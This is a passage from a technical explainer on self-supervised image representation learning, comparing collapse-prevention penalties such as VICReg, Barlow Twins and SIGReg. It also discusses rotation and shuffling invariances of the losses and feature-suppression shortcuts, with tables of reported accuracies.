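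They also added their penalties to SimSiam and BYOL, which allows a direct comparison with those methods' own ways of preventing collapse. SimSiam collapsed without its predictor and inner batch normalisation, but it scored 56.8% when the variance term was added and 66.1% with the covariance term as well. The variance term can therefore prevent complete collapse in place of the predictor.

The penalties made little difference to the complete methods. After 100 passes, the variance term raised BYOL's accuracy from 69.3% to 70.2%, but adding the covariance term lowered it to 69.5%. After 1,000 passes, the variance term's gain was only 0.2 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that BYOL and SimSiam decorrelate their features without an explicit penalty.

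### How wide the projector has to be

SimCLR and BYOL use projectors that make the embedding much smaller than the representation. Barlow Twins and VICReg work better with projectors that make it larger, which is why Bardes and colleagues call theirs an expander. They varied the width of all its layers together and trained for 100 passes:

| Width | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 256 | 55.9% |
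| 512 | 59.2% |
| 1,024 | 62.4% |
| 2,048 | 65.1% |
| 4,096 | 67.3% |
| 8,192 | 68.6% |
| 16,384 | 68.8% |

Barlow Twins also improved with each increase in output width that Zbontar and colleagues tried. BYOL did not benefit in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 74.1% with its usual 256-dimensional embedding to 72.3% with the Barlow Twins projector.

The extra width can't add information to the representation. Bardes and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear expander helps because decorrelating its outputs removes dependencies in the representation that correlation doesn't measure. For example, suppose the representation contains $x$, which is distributed symmetrically around zero, and $x^2$. These are uncorrelated even though the first determines the second. If the expander squares the first and copies the second, its two outputs are identical and the covariance term penalises them. A wider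 expander can compute more functions of this kind.

Later experiments suggest that the projector's output width matters less than it appears to in the table. In *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the embedding at 256 dimensions and raised VICReg's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.36% by tuning its settings. Using a projector with wider hidden layers raised accuracy to 65.01%. Accuracy peaked at 1,024 output dimensions, half the size of the representation. Bardes and colleagues had widened the hidden layers and the output together, so part of the gain they measured probably came from the hidden layers.

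### Results on ImageNet

Barlow Twins and VICReg both reach 73.2% accuracy with a linear probe after 1,000 training epochs, about a point below BYOL. They slightly outperform BYOL when the whole encoder is fine-tuned on a few labelled images.

| Method | Linear probe, all labels | Retrained on 1% of labels | Retrained on 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 55.0% | 69.7% |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 54.8% | 69.5% |
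| BYOL | 74.3% | 53.2% | 68.8% |

VICReg penalises each branch separately, while Barlow Twins correlates one branch with the other. This difference matters most when the branches are different networks. In tests by VICReg's developers, VICReg scored 66.2% and Barlow Twins 63.9% with a ResNet-50 on one branch and a small vision transformer on the other. When they classified environmental sounds, with raw audio on one branch and its spectrogram on the other, VICReg scored 78.4% and Barlow Twins 75.4%.

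### The link to contrastive losses

Garrido and colleagues prove that decorrelating dimensions is closely related to pushing different images apart with negative pairs.

Put the embeddings of a batch into a matrix $K$ with one row for each of $M$ dimensions and one column for each of $N$ images. The entries of $K^\top K$ are inner products between images, and the entries of $KK^\top$ are inner products between dimensions. Penalising the squared off-diagonal entries gives a contrastive loss and a covariance-type loss:

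$$L_c = \sum_{i \neq j}\left(K^\top K\right)_{ij}^2, \qquad L_{nc} = \sum_{i \neq j}\left(KK^\top\right)_{ij}^2.$$

If the embeddings have mean zero, $L_{nc}$ is VICReg's covariance term apart from a constant factor.

The sum of all the squared entries of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm. This sum is the same for both products, because the trace of a product doesn't change when its factors move round in a cycle:

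$$\|K^\top K\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(K^\top K K^\top K) = \operatorname{tr}(K K^\top K K^\top) = \|KK^\top\|_F^2.$$

The diagonal entries of $K^\top K$ are the squared lengths of the columns, and those of $KK^\top$ are the squared lengths of the rows. Separating the diagonals from the rest gives

$$L_{nc} + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\|\text{row } j\|^4 = L_c + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\text{column } i\|^4.$$

If all the row and column lengths are fixed, the two losses differ only by a constant. For example, take four images and two dimensions, with the values

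$$K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dimensions are uncorrelated in $K_1$ and copies of each other in $K_2$. Going from $K_1$ to $K_2$ raises $L_{nc}$ from 0 to 32 and $L_c$ from 16 to 48. Both increases are 32, so the two losses penalise the copying equally.

Methods usually fix only one set of lengths. SimCLR gives every image's embedding length 1, while Barlow Twins gives every dimension the same variance. SimCLR also differs from $L_c$ because InfoNCE uses signed similarities, so its loss is lower when different images have opposite embeddings than when they have perpendicular ones. Garrido and colleagues replaced the signed similarities with their absolute values and got 68.71% accuracy, compared with 68.61% for ordinary SimCLR, so this difference seems to matter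 little.

To test the link in practice, they changed VICReg into a contrastive method step by step. All the runs made 100 passes through ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VICReg | 68.13% |
| VICReg with an InfoNCE-style penalty on covariances | 68.00% |
| The same penalty applied to images instead of dimensions | 67.92% |
| SimCLR with its original settings | 66.33% |
| SimCLR with new settings and VICReg's projector | 68.6% |

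Switching from dimensions to images, the step that isolates the difference between the two families, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. SimCLR's lower score came largely from its settings. The team changed SimCLR's temperature to 0.15, tuned its learning rate and avoided an error in popular implementations that made the gradients too small on multiple processors.

After 1,000 passes, VICReg still led a version of SimCLR with standardised dimensions by 0.7 points, 73.3% to 72.6%. Garrido and colleagues attribute this gap to limited tuning, which is plausible but untested. Their results make it doubtful that covariance methods' earlier lead over SimCLR came from avoiding negative pairs.

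### Dependencies that covariance misses

Embedding dimensions can be dependent even when every pair has zero covariance. For example, if the projector output both $x$ and $x^2$, with $x$ distributed symmetrically about zero, the covariance penalty for that pair would be zero even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

A dimension can also be redundant even when its correlation with each of the others is small. Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, give the example of a dimension that is the sum of all the others, rescaled to variance 1. With 100 independent dimensions, the rescaled sum has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of them. VICReg's covariance term would be about 0.02 for each branch, although the sum adds no information.

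Zollikofer and colleagues tested whether it helps to remove the dependencies that covariance misses. They trained a second network to predict hidden embedding dimensions from the visible ones, and trained the encoder to make this prediction as hard as possible while keeping the two views correlated. The method was competitive with existing ones, but removing more redundancy did not improve accuracy on later tasks. Across self-supervised methods, redundancy in the representation was only weakly related to accuracy. So although such dependencies exist, they may not be what limits these methods.

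The variance and covariance penalties also do little to constrain the shape of the distribution. In two dimensions, three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle can have variance 1 in each dimension and zero covariance. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ points are enough, so a network with 128-dimensional embeddings could satisfy both penalties with only 129 distinct outputs. Penalties on the whole distribution can rule out such solutions.

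### Estimates from a single batch

The loss uses the covariance matrix of one batch, which can differ greatly from that of the whole dataset. If the dimensions are independent and each has variance 1 in the batch, the average squared covariance between two of them is $1/(n-1)$. VICReg's covariance term is then about $(d-1)/(n-1)$ for each branch. With 8,192 dimensions, the term is about 4 for a batch of 2,048 and 32 for a batch of 256.

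At a batch size of 256, the penalties for the two branches add up to 64, more than the 49.5 for a constant output. Shrinking the embeddings reduces this total. Without the agreement term, the total is lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.58, well below VICReg's target of 1.

Accuracy nevertheless depends little on batch size. Bardes and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size and trained for 100 passes:

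| Batch size | VICReg |
|---|---|
| 128 | 67.3% |
| 256 | 67.9% |
| 512 | 68.2% |
| 1,024 | 68.3% |
| 2,048 | 68.6% |
| 4,096 | 67.8% |

Zbontar and colleagues likewise found that Barlow Twins was almost unaffected by a batch size of 256. One likely reason is that chance correlations vary in direction from batch to batch, so their effects on the weights largely cancel over many steps, while real correlations push the weights the same way every time. Whitening is more sensitive to a poor estimate because it multiplies the embeddings by a matrix computed from the batch, so an error in that matrix changes the embeddings before the program compares them.

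## Penalties on the whole distribution of embeddings

A penalty can specify the full distribution that the embeddings should follow, rather than controlling only their variances and correlations, as VICReg does. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) introduced one such penalty, SIGReg, in *LeJEPA*. It pushes embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, which spreads equally in all directions. Their method, LeJEPA, combines SIGReg with an agreement loss and uses no negative pairs, predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average target.

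### Why an isotropic Gaussian?

Balestriero and LeCun ask which distribution of embeddings is best when the later task is unknown. They start with a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. If the correct answer depends on only one direction of the embedding, the penalty shrinks the probe's weight in that direction by a fraction $w/(v+w)$, where $v$ is the embedding's variance in that direction and $w$ is the strength of the penalty.

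When two dimensions have a total variance of 2 and $w = 0.1$, equal variances of 1 make the probe's weight 9% too small in either direction. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the weight is 5% too small in the strong direction and 50% too small in the weak one. Equal variances therefore protect against the worst case but are slightly worse for a task that depends on the strong direction.

The paper also proves that unequal variances make the fitted weights less certain when the probe has no penalty. This has little bearing on accuracy, because an unpenalised linear probe makes the same predictions after any invertible linear rescaling of the embeddings.

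Linear probes favour equal variances, but they don't favour a Gaussian over other shapes. The argument for a Gaussian comes from a nearest-neighbour probe, which averages the labels of all training points within a small radius. If the points are denser on one side of the query, the average leans towards that side. Averaged over many tasks, the part of the squared bias that depends on the distribution $p$ is proportional to its Fisher information,

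$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log p(z)\|^2 \ge \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Only a Gaussian reaches the lower bound. The bound is the sum of $1/\text{variance}$ over the principal directions, so for a fixed total variance it is smallest when all the variances are equal. In the two-dimensional example, it is 2 for equal variances and about 10.5 for unequal ones. Balestriero and LeCun reach the same optimum for a kernel probe, which weights neighbours by distance, but there they minimise an upper bound on the bias.

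The proof assumes a smooth density, a small radius, and queries from the same distribution as the training points. It also assumes that labels are equally likely to change in every direction, at every point in the embedding space. *MM-LeJEPA* (Bai, Gong and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument and makes explicit another assumption, that the set of tasks stays fixed while the distribution of embeddings changes.

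That last assumption is doubtful for real tasks, which depend on images, not embeddings. An encoder that gathers all dogs into one tight cluster also changes how the label "dog" varies across the embedding space. Tight clusters have high Fisher information, yet they make dogs easy to recognise. So the theorem doesn't show that an isotropic Gaussian is best for classifying photographs.

### SIGReg step by step

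Existing tests for a high-dimensional Gaussian are expensive, so SIGReg uses many one-dimensional tests instead:

1. Draw random directions, each a vector $a$ of length 1. The recommended number is 1,024.
2. Project the batch of $N$ embeddings onto each direction by computing $a \cdot z_n$, which gives $N$ numbers per direction.
3. Measure how far each set of numbers is from a standard normal distribution.
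4. Average the results over all directions.

The third step uses the characteristic function, the average of $e^{itx}$ over the numbers $x$ for each value of $t$. It determines the distribution completely, and for a standard normal it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. The Epps–Pulley test measures the squared difference:

$$T(a) = N\int \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{it\,a\cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt.$$

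The program approximates the integral using 17 values of $t$ between -5 and 5.

With a batch of 256, samples from a standard normal have an average score of about 1.06. If every embedding is zero, the score is about 105. A projection in which half the values are 1 and half are -1 has the same mean and variance as a standard normal, but its score is about 28.

LeJEPA gives SIGReg a default weight of 0.05 and the agreement loss a weight of 0.95. An encoder that outputs zero for every image then has a total loss of about 5.2. With eight views per image, Gaussian embeddings with no agreement between views have a loss of about 1.2, so a constant output doesn't minimise the loss at these weights.

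If the one-dimensional test checks only that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, LeJEPA becomes VICReg as the number of directions grows. This is because a variance of 1 in every direction forces the covariance matrix to be the identity. Balestriero and LeCun advise against this test because other distributions can match any finite number of the target's moments (averages of powers of the data). Using higher moments makes the gradients unstable, and tests that sort the data are hard to split across processors. A test based on the characteristic function avoids both problems, because the function is a simple average over the data and its gradients stay bounded.

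### What a finite number of directions misses

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections onto every direction are identical. The characteristic function of the full distribution at the point $ta$ equals the characteristic function of its projection onto the direction $a$, evaluated at $t$. Every point in the space can be written as $ta$, so the projections together determine the whole characteristic function.

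In general, the distribution has to be tested along all directions. Suppose half of all embeddings have the form $(x, x)$ and the other half $(x, -x)$, where $x$ is standard normal, so that the points form an X. Both coordinates are standard normal and uncorrelated, so neither VICReg's penalties nor tests along the two axes detect a problem. A test along either diagonal does, because half the points project to exactly zero.

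Balestriero and LeCun prove that if the embeddings pass the test on $M$ fixed directions, the average error over all directions is at most proportional to $M^{-2\alpha/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the distribution is. In 65 dimensions, going from 1 direction to 1,024 divides this bound by 1,024 if $\alpha = 32$, but only by about 1.24 if $\alpha = 1$. Balestriero and LeCun expect deep networks to produce smooth distributions.

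They also draw new directions at every training step, so the gaps don't stay in the same place. They report that 16 new directions per step work better than thousands of fixed ones. In one test, they took 100 points in 1,024 dimensions and arranged two of the coordinates in an X. Ten new directions per step were enough for gradient descent to unfold the X.

### Results on images

On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 77.1% accuracy with a vision transformer of 304 million weights (ViT-L), 78.5% with a ConvNeXt V2 of 660 million weights, and 79%, the best reported score, with a larger transformer, ViT-H. Balestriero and LeCun also trained about 50 small networks from eight architecture families on a ten-class subset, and all of them scored between 91.5% and 95%. A model with 1.8 billion weights also trained stably.

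Frozen networks were tested on eight other datasets, and their accuracies were averaged, for comparison with methods that use a moving-average target. STOP is a version of I-JEPA that adds randomness to the prediction task.

| Method | Weights | Passes through ImageNet | One label per class | Ten labels per class | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 million | 100 | 29.6% | 61.0% | 79.5% |
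| LeJEPA, ConvNeXt V2 | 660 million | 100 | 31.6% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632 million | 300 | 30.2% | 60.5% | 78.5% |
| I-JEPA with STOP, ViT-H | 632 million | 300 | 32.1% | 62.9% | 80.7% |

In these averages, LeJEPA roughly matches I-JEPA after a third as many training passes, and I-JEPA with STOP is ahead of both. The averages therefore don't support Balestriero and LeCun's claim that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* also reports beating LeJEPA with the same architecture and a moving-average target, though with a longer training schedule.

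LeJEPA did better on specialised data. Networks trained with it on only the 11,000 galaxy images in Galaxy10's training set beat DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from natural images.

LeJEPA's training loss also helps predict probe accuracy, unlike that of BYOL or SimSiam. Its rank correlation with probe accuracy was about 85%. The correlation rose to nearly 99% when the authors divided the loss by a power of SIGReg's weight, but they chose that power to fit the results, so the 85% figure is more reliable.

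### A predictive model without a stop-gradient

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Balestriero and LeCun were on the team. An encoder turns each video frame into 192 numbers, and a predictor uses recent embeddings and an action to estimate the next embedding. The whole model has 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its loss is

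$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 0.1\,\text{SIGReg}(Z),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $Z$ contains the embeddings in the batch. Gradients flow into both the prediction and its target, so only SIGReg stands in the way of collapse. Many other world models block the gradient into the target. One example is TD-MPC2, which also learns from rewards, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026).

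To plan, the program samples action sequences, predicts the final embedding for each, and favours those that end closest to the embedding of a goal image. Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, which uses a seven-term loss based on VICReg, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder. LeWorldModel beat both models at pushing a block to a target and at moving a two-jointed arm. Its success rate on the block task was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it represents each frame with far fewer numbers.

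DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both rivals were better at the simplest task, moving an agent between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the images in this task vary in too few ways to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian, so SIGReg may distort the embeddings. The LeJEPA paper acknowledges this limitation.

SIGReg also works for video without actions. It is the penalty in LeVJEPA, as Bai and colleagues note.

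### Can SIGReg detect missing dimensions?

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to 48 of 64 available dimensions, then moved the points within that subspace to minimise SIGReg. Every batch passed the test at the usual 5% level. With only 32 dimensions, 90% still passed. Using more directions didn't reveal the missing dimensions, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did.

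The reason is that a low-rank Gaussian still looks normal along any single direction, and only its variance is slightly wrong. If it uses $r$ of $d$ dimensions and has the right total variance, the variance along a random direction has a mean of 1 and itself varies between directions by

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)},$$

which is about 0.010 for 48 of 64 dimensions. But even with a perfect Gaussian, the variance measured from 256 numbers fluctuates by about $2/256 \approx 0.008$, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. With 1,024 embeddings, the fluctuation falls to 0.002. For a fixed share of missing dimensions, the first quantity shrinks as $d$ grows, so the test gets weaker in higher dimensions.

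These batches are the worst an optimiser could find, and training may never produce them. Das and Chaudhari also prove that low-rank Gaussian embeddings get a higher SIGReg penalty on average than full-rank ones, so a weak push towards full rank could add up over many training steps. However, they found that throughout LeJEPA training, the embeddings' participation ratio, another count of the dimensions in use, stayed far below the number available. SIGReg's weakness may not be the only cause, because the agreement loss shrinks directions in which views disagree.

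Balestriero and LeCun's experiments partly fit this criticism. Accuracy was 75.3% to 75.7% with 64-dimensional embeddings and 73.7% to 74.8% with 1,024-dimensional ones, whereas VICReg improves with width. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 increased accuracy from 72.2% to 74.7%, but it fell to 74.1% at 1,024. Balestriero and LeCun present these results as evidence of stability because no setting caused collapse. Das and Chaudhari emphasise the size of the differences, and found that changing SIGReg's weight could alter accuracy by up to 7.7 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

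### Length and direction

Das and Chaudhari's alternative, PolarReg, treats the length and direction of each embedding separately. In an isotropic Gaussian, the lengths follow a chi distribution and the directions spread evenly over a sphere. PolarReg sorts the lengths in a batch and penalises their squared differences from the values expected under the chi distribution. It does the same for the cosines between the embeddings of all pairs of images, using the values expected for evenly spread directions.

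The cosines show missing dimensions much more clearly. For 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the average squared cosine is $1/64 \approx 0.0156$, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If the embeddings use only 48 dimensions, the average can't fall below about 0.0170, which is roughly 11 standard deviations above the average for random directions in all 64. But a batch of 256 has 32,640 pairs to sort, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size, while SIGReg's computation grows only in proportion to batch size.

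Das and Chaudhari also argue that an isotropic Gaussian is the wrong target. In such a distribution, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But if all views of image $i$ have the same length $\rho_i$, LeJEPA's agreement loss is proportional to

$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i,$$

where $D_i$ measures how much the directions of the views differ. Take a clear photograph with $D = 0.1$, an ambiguous one with $D = 0.4$, and embedding lengths of 8.7 and 7.3, which are typical in 64 dimensions. The sum is 28.9 if the ambiguous photograph gets the shorter embedding and 35.6 if it gets the longer one. The agreement loss therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images, while SIGReg pushes against any such link. In a trained LeJEPA model, photographs of ferrets that were far from the centre of their class did tend to have shorter embeddings.

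Das and Chaudhari tested whether independence helps by training a vision transformer for 100 passes over the 100-class subset, with three runs per method. Higher values in the last column mean a stronger link between length and direction.

| Penalty | Linear probe accuracy | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.0% | 114.7 |

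Enforcing the Gaussian more accurately improved on SIGReg by about a point, and dropping the independence requirement added another point. On the full ImageNet, a ViT-L with PolarReg matched the final accuracy of LeJEPA and its variant VISReg after 86 passes, while they took 4.7 times as many. The PolarReg model finished 1.8 points higher.

The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. PolarReg still penalizes departures from directions spread evenly over the sphere and from the distribution of lengths in an isotropic Gaussian. In high dimensions those lengths are nearly equal, so embeddings that met both conditions exactly would be close to isotropic. The results support a stronger penalty and a link between length and direction, but they aren't evidence for letting embeddings occupy fewer dimensions.

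### Other distributional penalties

*Radial-VCReg* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) keeps VICReg's variance and covariance terms and adds a penalty that pushes embedding lengths towards the chi distribution. Balestriero and LeCun are also co-authors. Adding this penalty moves the X-shaped distribution closer to a Gaussian, while VICReg's penalties alone leave it unchanged. The extra penalty doesn't guarantee a Gaussian, because it ignores how the embeddings' directions are distributed.

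With 512-dimensional embeddings, the length penalty raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.2% to 66.0%. With 2,048 dimensions, the gain was 0.3 points, within the variation between runs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain fell from 1.5 points at 512 dimensions to zero at 8,192. Kuang and colleagues compare their method with VICReg, so these results don't show whether their method is better than SIGReg.

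Another approach is to model the embeddings of both views with one joint Gaussian and train the network to make the observed pairs likely. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, identifies a trap in doing this with a covariance matrix $C$ computed from the batch. If $u_n$ joins the two $d$-dimensional embeddings of image $n$ and the mean is zero, then

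$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n^\top C^{-1} u_n = \operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C) = 2d.$$

This term should pull matching views together, but it is constant whenever $C$ is invertible. The remaining term, $\log\det C$, falls as the embeddings shrink, so it favours collapse. One of Huang's remedies replaces the batch covariance with a mixture of Gaussians that the network learns during training.

Bai and colleagues keep LeJEPA's reasoning but change its assumption about tasks. If labels tend to change more in some directions than in others, the best Gaussian is not isotropic. When the average squared slope of the labels is four times as large in one direction as in another, the best variance is twice as large in the first direction.

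When data has both sound and video, the two embeddings should share some information, since an object such as a guitar is recognisable from both its sound and its appearance. An isotropic target for the combined embedding penalises the correlation that this shared information produces. Bai and colleagues derive a target in which the audio and video embeddings are each isotropic, but their matching dimensions have a correlation $\rho$. If the slopes of the labels along matching dimensions have a correlation of 0.8, the best $\rho$ is 0.5.

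A fixed linear transformation turns this target into a standard Gaussian, so the program can apply SIGReg as before. The derivation assumes that the relation between the audio and video directions is the same for every task. Bai and colleagues report results competitive with other open-source audio-visual methods. However, the method adds a setting, $\rho$, which users must choose without knowing the true mix of later tasks.

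## What an uncollapsed representation can still lack

A penalty such as SIGReg controls the overall distribution of the embeddings, but not which image gets which embedding. A network can therefore spread its outputs perfectly and still be useless for telling dogs from cats. Negative pairs don't rule this out either, and neither do BYOL's predictor and moving average.

### Rotated embeddings have the same loss

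Suppose someone multiplies every embedding by the same rotation matrix $R$. Because $R^\top R = I$,

$$(Rz_1)\cdot(Rz_2) = z_1^\top R^\top R\, z_2 = z_1 \cdot z_2.$$

Rotating every embedding by the same matrix $R$ preserves all lengths, distances and cosines, so the agreement loss and InfoNCE don't change. Rotation also leaves an isotropic Gaussian unchanged and turns an identity covariance matrix into $RIR^\top = I$, so embeddings that satisfy SIGReg or VICReg perfectly still do.

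Suppose one dimension of a representation $z$ records an object's shape $s$ and another its colour $c$. After a 45-degree rotation $R$, the two dimensions hold $(s-c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so neither records shape alone. A linear probe works equally well after the rotation because its weights $w$ can be rotated to match, since $(Rw)\cdot(Rz) = w \cdot z$. But the probe needs labels to find the direction that represents shape. Without labels or other outside information, nobody can assume that a given dimension represents a particular property.

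The loss can constrain embeddings even less in methods with a predictor. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if a predictor $p$ makes no errors, multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix $A$ and replacing the predictor with $A\,p(A^{-1}z)$ keeps the loss at zero. $A$ can stretch as well as rotate, so the loss doesn't determine distances between embeddings either. Two networks trained separately may learn the same information in different coordinates, in which case a linear map can align them.

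### Shuffled embeddings can have the same loss too

Rotation keeps similar images close together. A more damaging change is to leave the set of embeddings alone and reassign them to different images.

Suppose the embeddings of two dog images and two cat images lie at the corners of a square, one at each corner. A straight line can separate the dogs from the cats if the dogs are at neighbouring corners, but not if they are at opposite corners. As long as both views of each image map to the same corner, both arrangements have zero agreement loss and the same distances for a contrastive loss to average. They also have the same covariance matrix and effective rank.

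Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, turn this into a theorem about contrastive losses. Their premises are:

- Two different inputs never produce the same view.
- There are $N$ equally likely inputs, half with each of two labels.
- The number of embedding dimensions $d$ is small compared with $N$.
- The encoder can be any function at all.

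Under these premises, for every encoder there is another whose contrastive loss is no higher, but on which the best linear classifier has an error rate of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log N}{N}}\right),$$

which is close to guessing when $N$ is large.

The proof first replaces the embeddings of each input's views with their average. This can't raise the loss, because the loss is convex in the relevant sense. The step needs the first premise, since a view shared by two inputs might otherwise have to take two different embeddings. The proof then shuffles the embeddings among the inputs, which doesn't change the loss because the loss averages over all pairs of inputs.

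A linear classifier performs poorly on almost every shuffle. In 128 dimensions, it can divide a million points in fewer than $10^{768}$ ways, but there are about $10^{301{,}000}$ ways to assign one label to half of them and a second label to the rest.

Averaging doesn't work if embeddings must have length 1, because the average of different unit vectors is shorter. For that case, the proof shuffles whole sets of view embeddings instead. It assumes that every image goes through the same random process of cropping and recolouring, as it does in ordinary augmentation programs.

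### The architecture has to make up the difference

The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist. To see whether training finds them, Saunshi and colleagues built a small artificial task. Each input is a list of numbers, all 1 or -1, and the label depends only on the first few. The augmentation keeps those unchanged and multiplies all the others by one random number between 0 and 1. This preserves every sign, so each view still identifies its input exactly. The theorem therefore applies, even though the augmentation looks helpful because it changes only the numbers that are irrelevant to the label.

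| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless solution, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Trained two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, the one with the highest loss is the most accurate. A linear encoder can't compute signs, so it can't undo the random scaling. It can most easily make two views agree by ignoring the scaled numbers. The two-layer network is flexible enough to use them. Weight decay barely changes that network's loss but raises its accuracy by 15 points.

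Something similar happens with photographs. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image, so that every view carried a mark of the image it came from. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which build in fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but their accuracy was close to guessing. The ResNet did not use the extra pixels and classified well. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations and no added pixels, all three architectures behaved alike. Even then, the team could produce a network with low loss and poor accuracy by slightly altering the ResNet and deliberately training it to classify badly.

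The first premise may be nearly true of ordinary training. For each CIFAR-10 class, the team trained a classifier to identify which of the class's 5,000 images a new view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. But few photographs in a set of 5,000 have near-duplicates, so views might overlap more across all possible photographs.

On news articles sorted into four topics, the simplest encoder, which averages word vectors and ignores word order, did best, with about 90% accuracy. When the two views were random halves of an article, a recurrent network and a transformer both did badly despite low losses. Allowing the full article as a third kind of view fixed both. Existing theory doesn't explain this, because adding the full article makes views of different articles less likely to overlap.

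### Colour as a shortcut

A network can find an easy way to match views even in photographs without added marks. When random cropping is the only augmentation, it can match them by colour, since crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms (proportions of each colour).

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Full set without colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
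| Random crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

These are linear probe accuracies on ImageNet from Grill and colleagues. Removing the colour distortion causes most of the drop in accuracy. None of the networks collapsed, since even 40.3% is far above the 0.1% that a constant output would score.

BYOL loses less than half as much as SimCLR, and Grill and colleagues attribute this to BYOL having to predict the whole target embedding. That might slow the loss of a feature, but only while the target still contains that feature.

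Colour distortion works because it makes colour an unreliable way to match views, so the network has to use something else.

### Easy features displace harder ones

The colour shortcut is one case of feature suppression, in which a network learns some of the features that two views share and ignores others. Chen, Luo and Li measured this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) by controlling how easy each feature was to learn.

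One experiment used images of two handwritten digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. A ResNet-18 was trained on these images with SimCLR, using random crops. A linear probe was then used to test whether the representation could identify a digit of each size shown on its own.

| Width of larger digit | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Small digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Larger digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
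|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 98.9% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scores about 17% on the small digit, so SimCLR learns almost nothing about it at a temperature of 0.2 and a width of 60 or more. The network did learn the small digit when trained with labels, so the digit was not too hard to detect. A lower temperature helps, probably because it puts more weight on the negatives most similar to the original image. These often have a similar large digit, so the network can distinguish them from the original only by using the small one.

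In another experiment, the team attached a random number to each image as extra channels and kept it the same in both views. A few bits were enough to ruin what SimCLR learned from handwritten digits, and the same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 13 random bits, for example, there are 8,192 possible numbers, so in a SimCLR batch with 8,190 negatives, only about one negative on average shares a given view's number. The network can then match nearly every view without using the picture's content. Offsetting each further bit would require doubling the batch size.

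The extra bits barely harmed the performance of a variational autoencoder, which has to rebuild its input. They did harm BYOL's performance in a preliminary test, so its resistance to the colour shortcut doesn't extend to every shortcut. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their images aren't fully realistic. Photographs don't normally have random numbers added to them, but a watermark or a hospital's label on an X-ray could have a similar effect.

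### A lower loss can mean a worse representation

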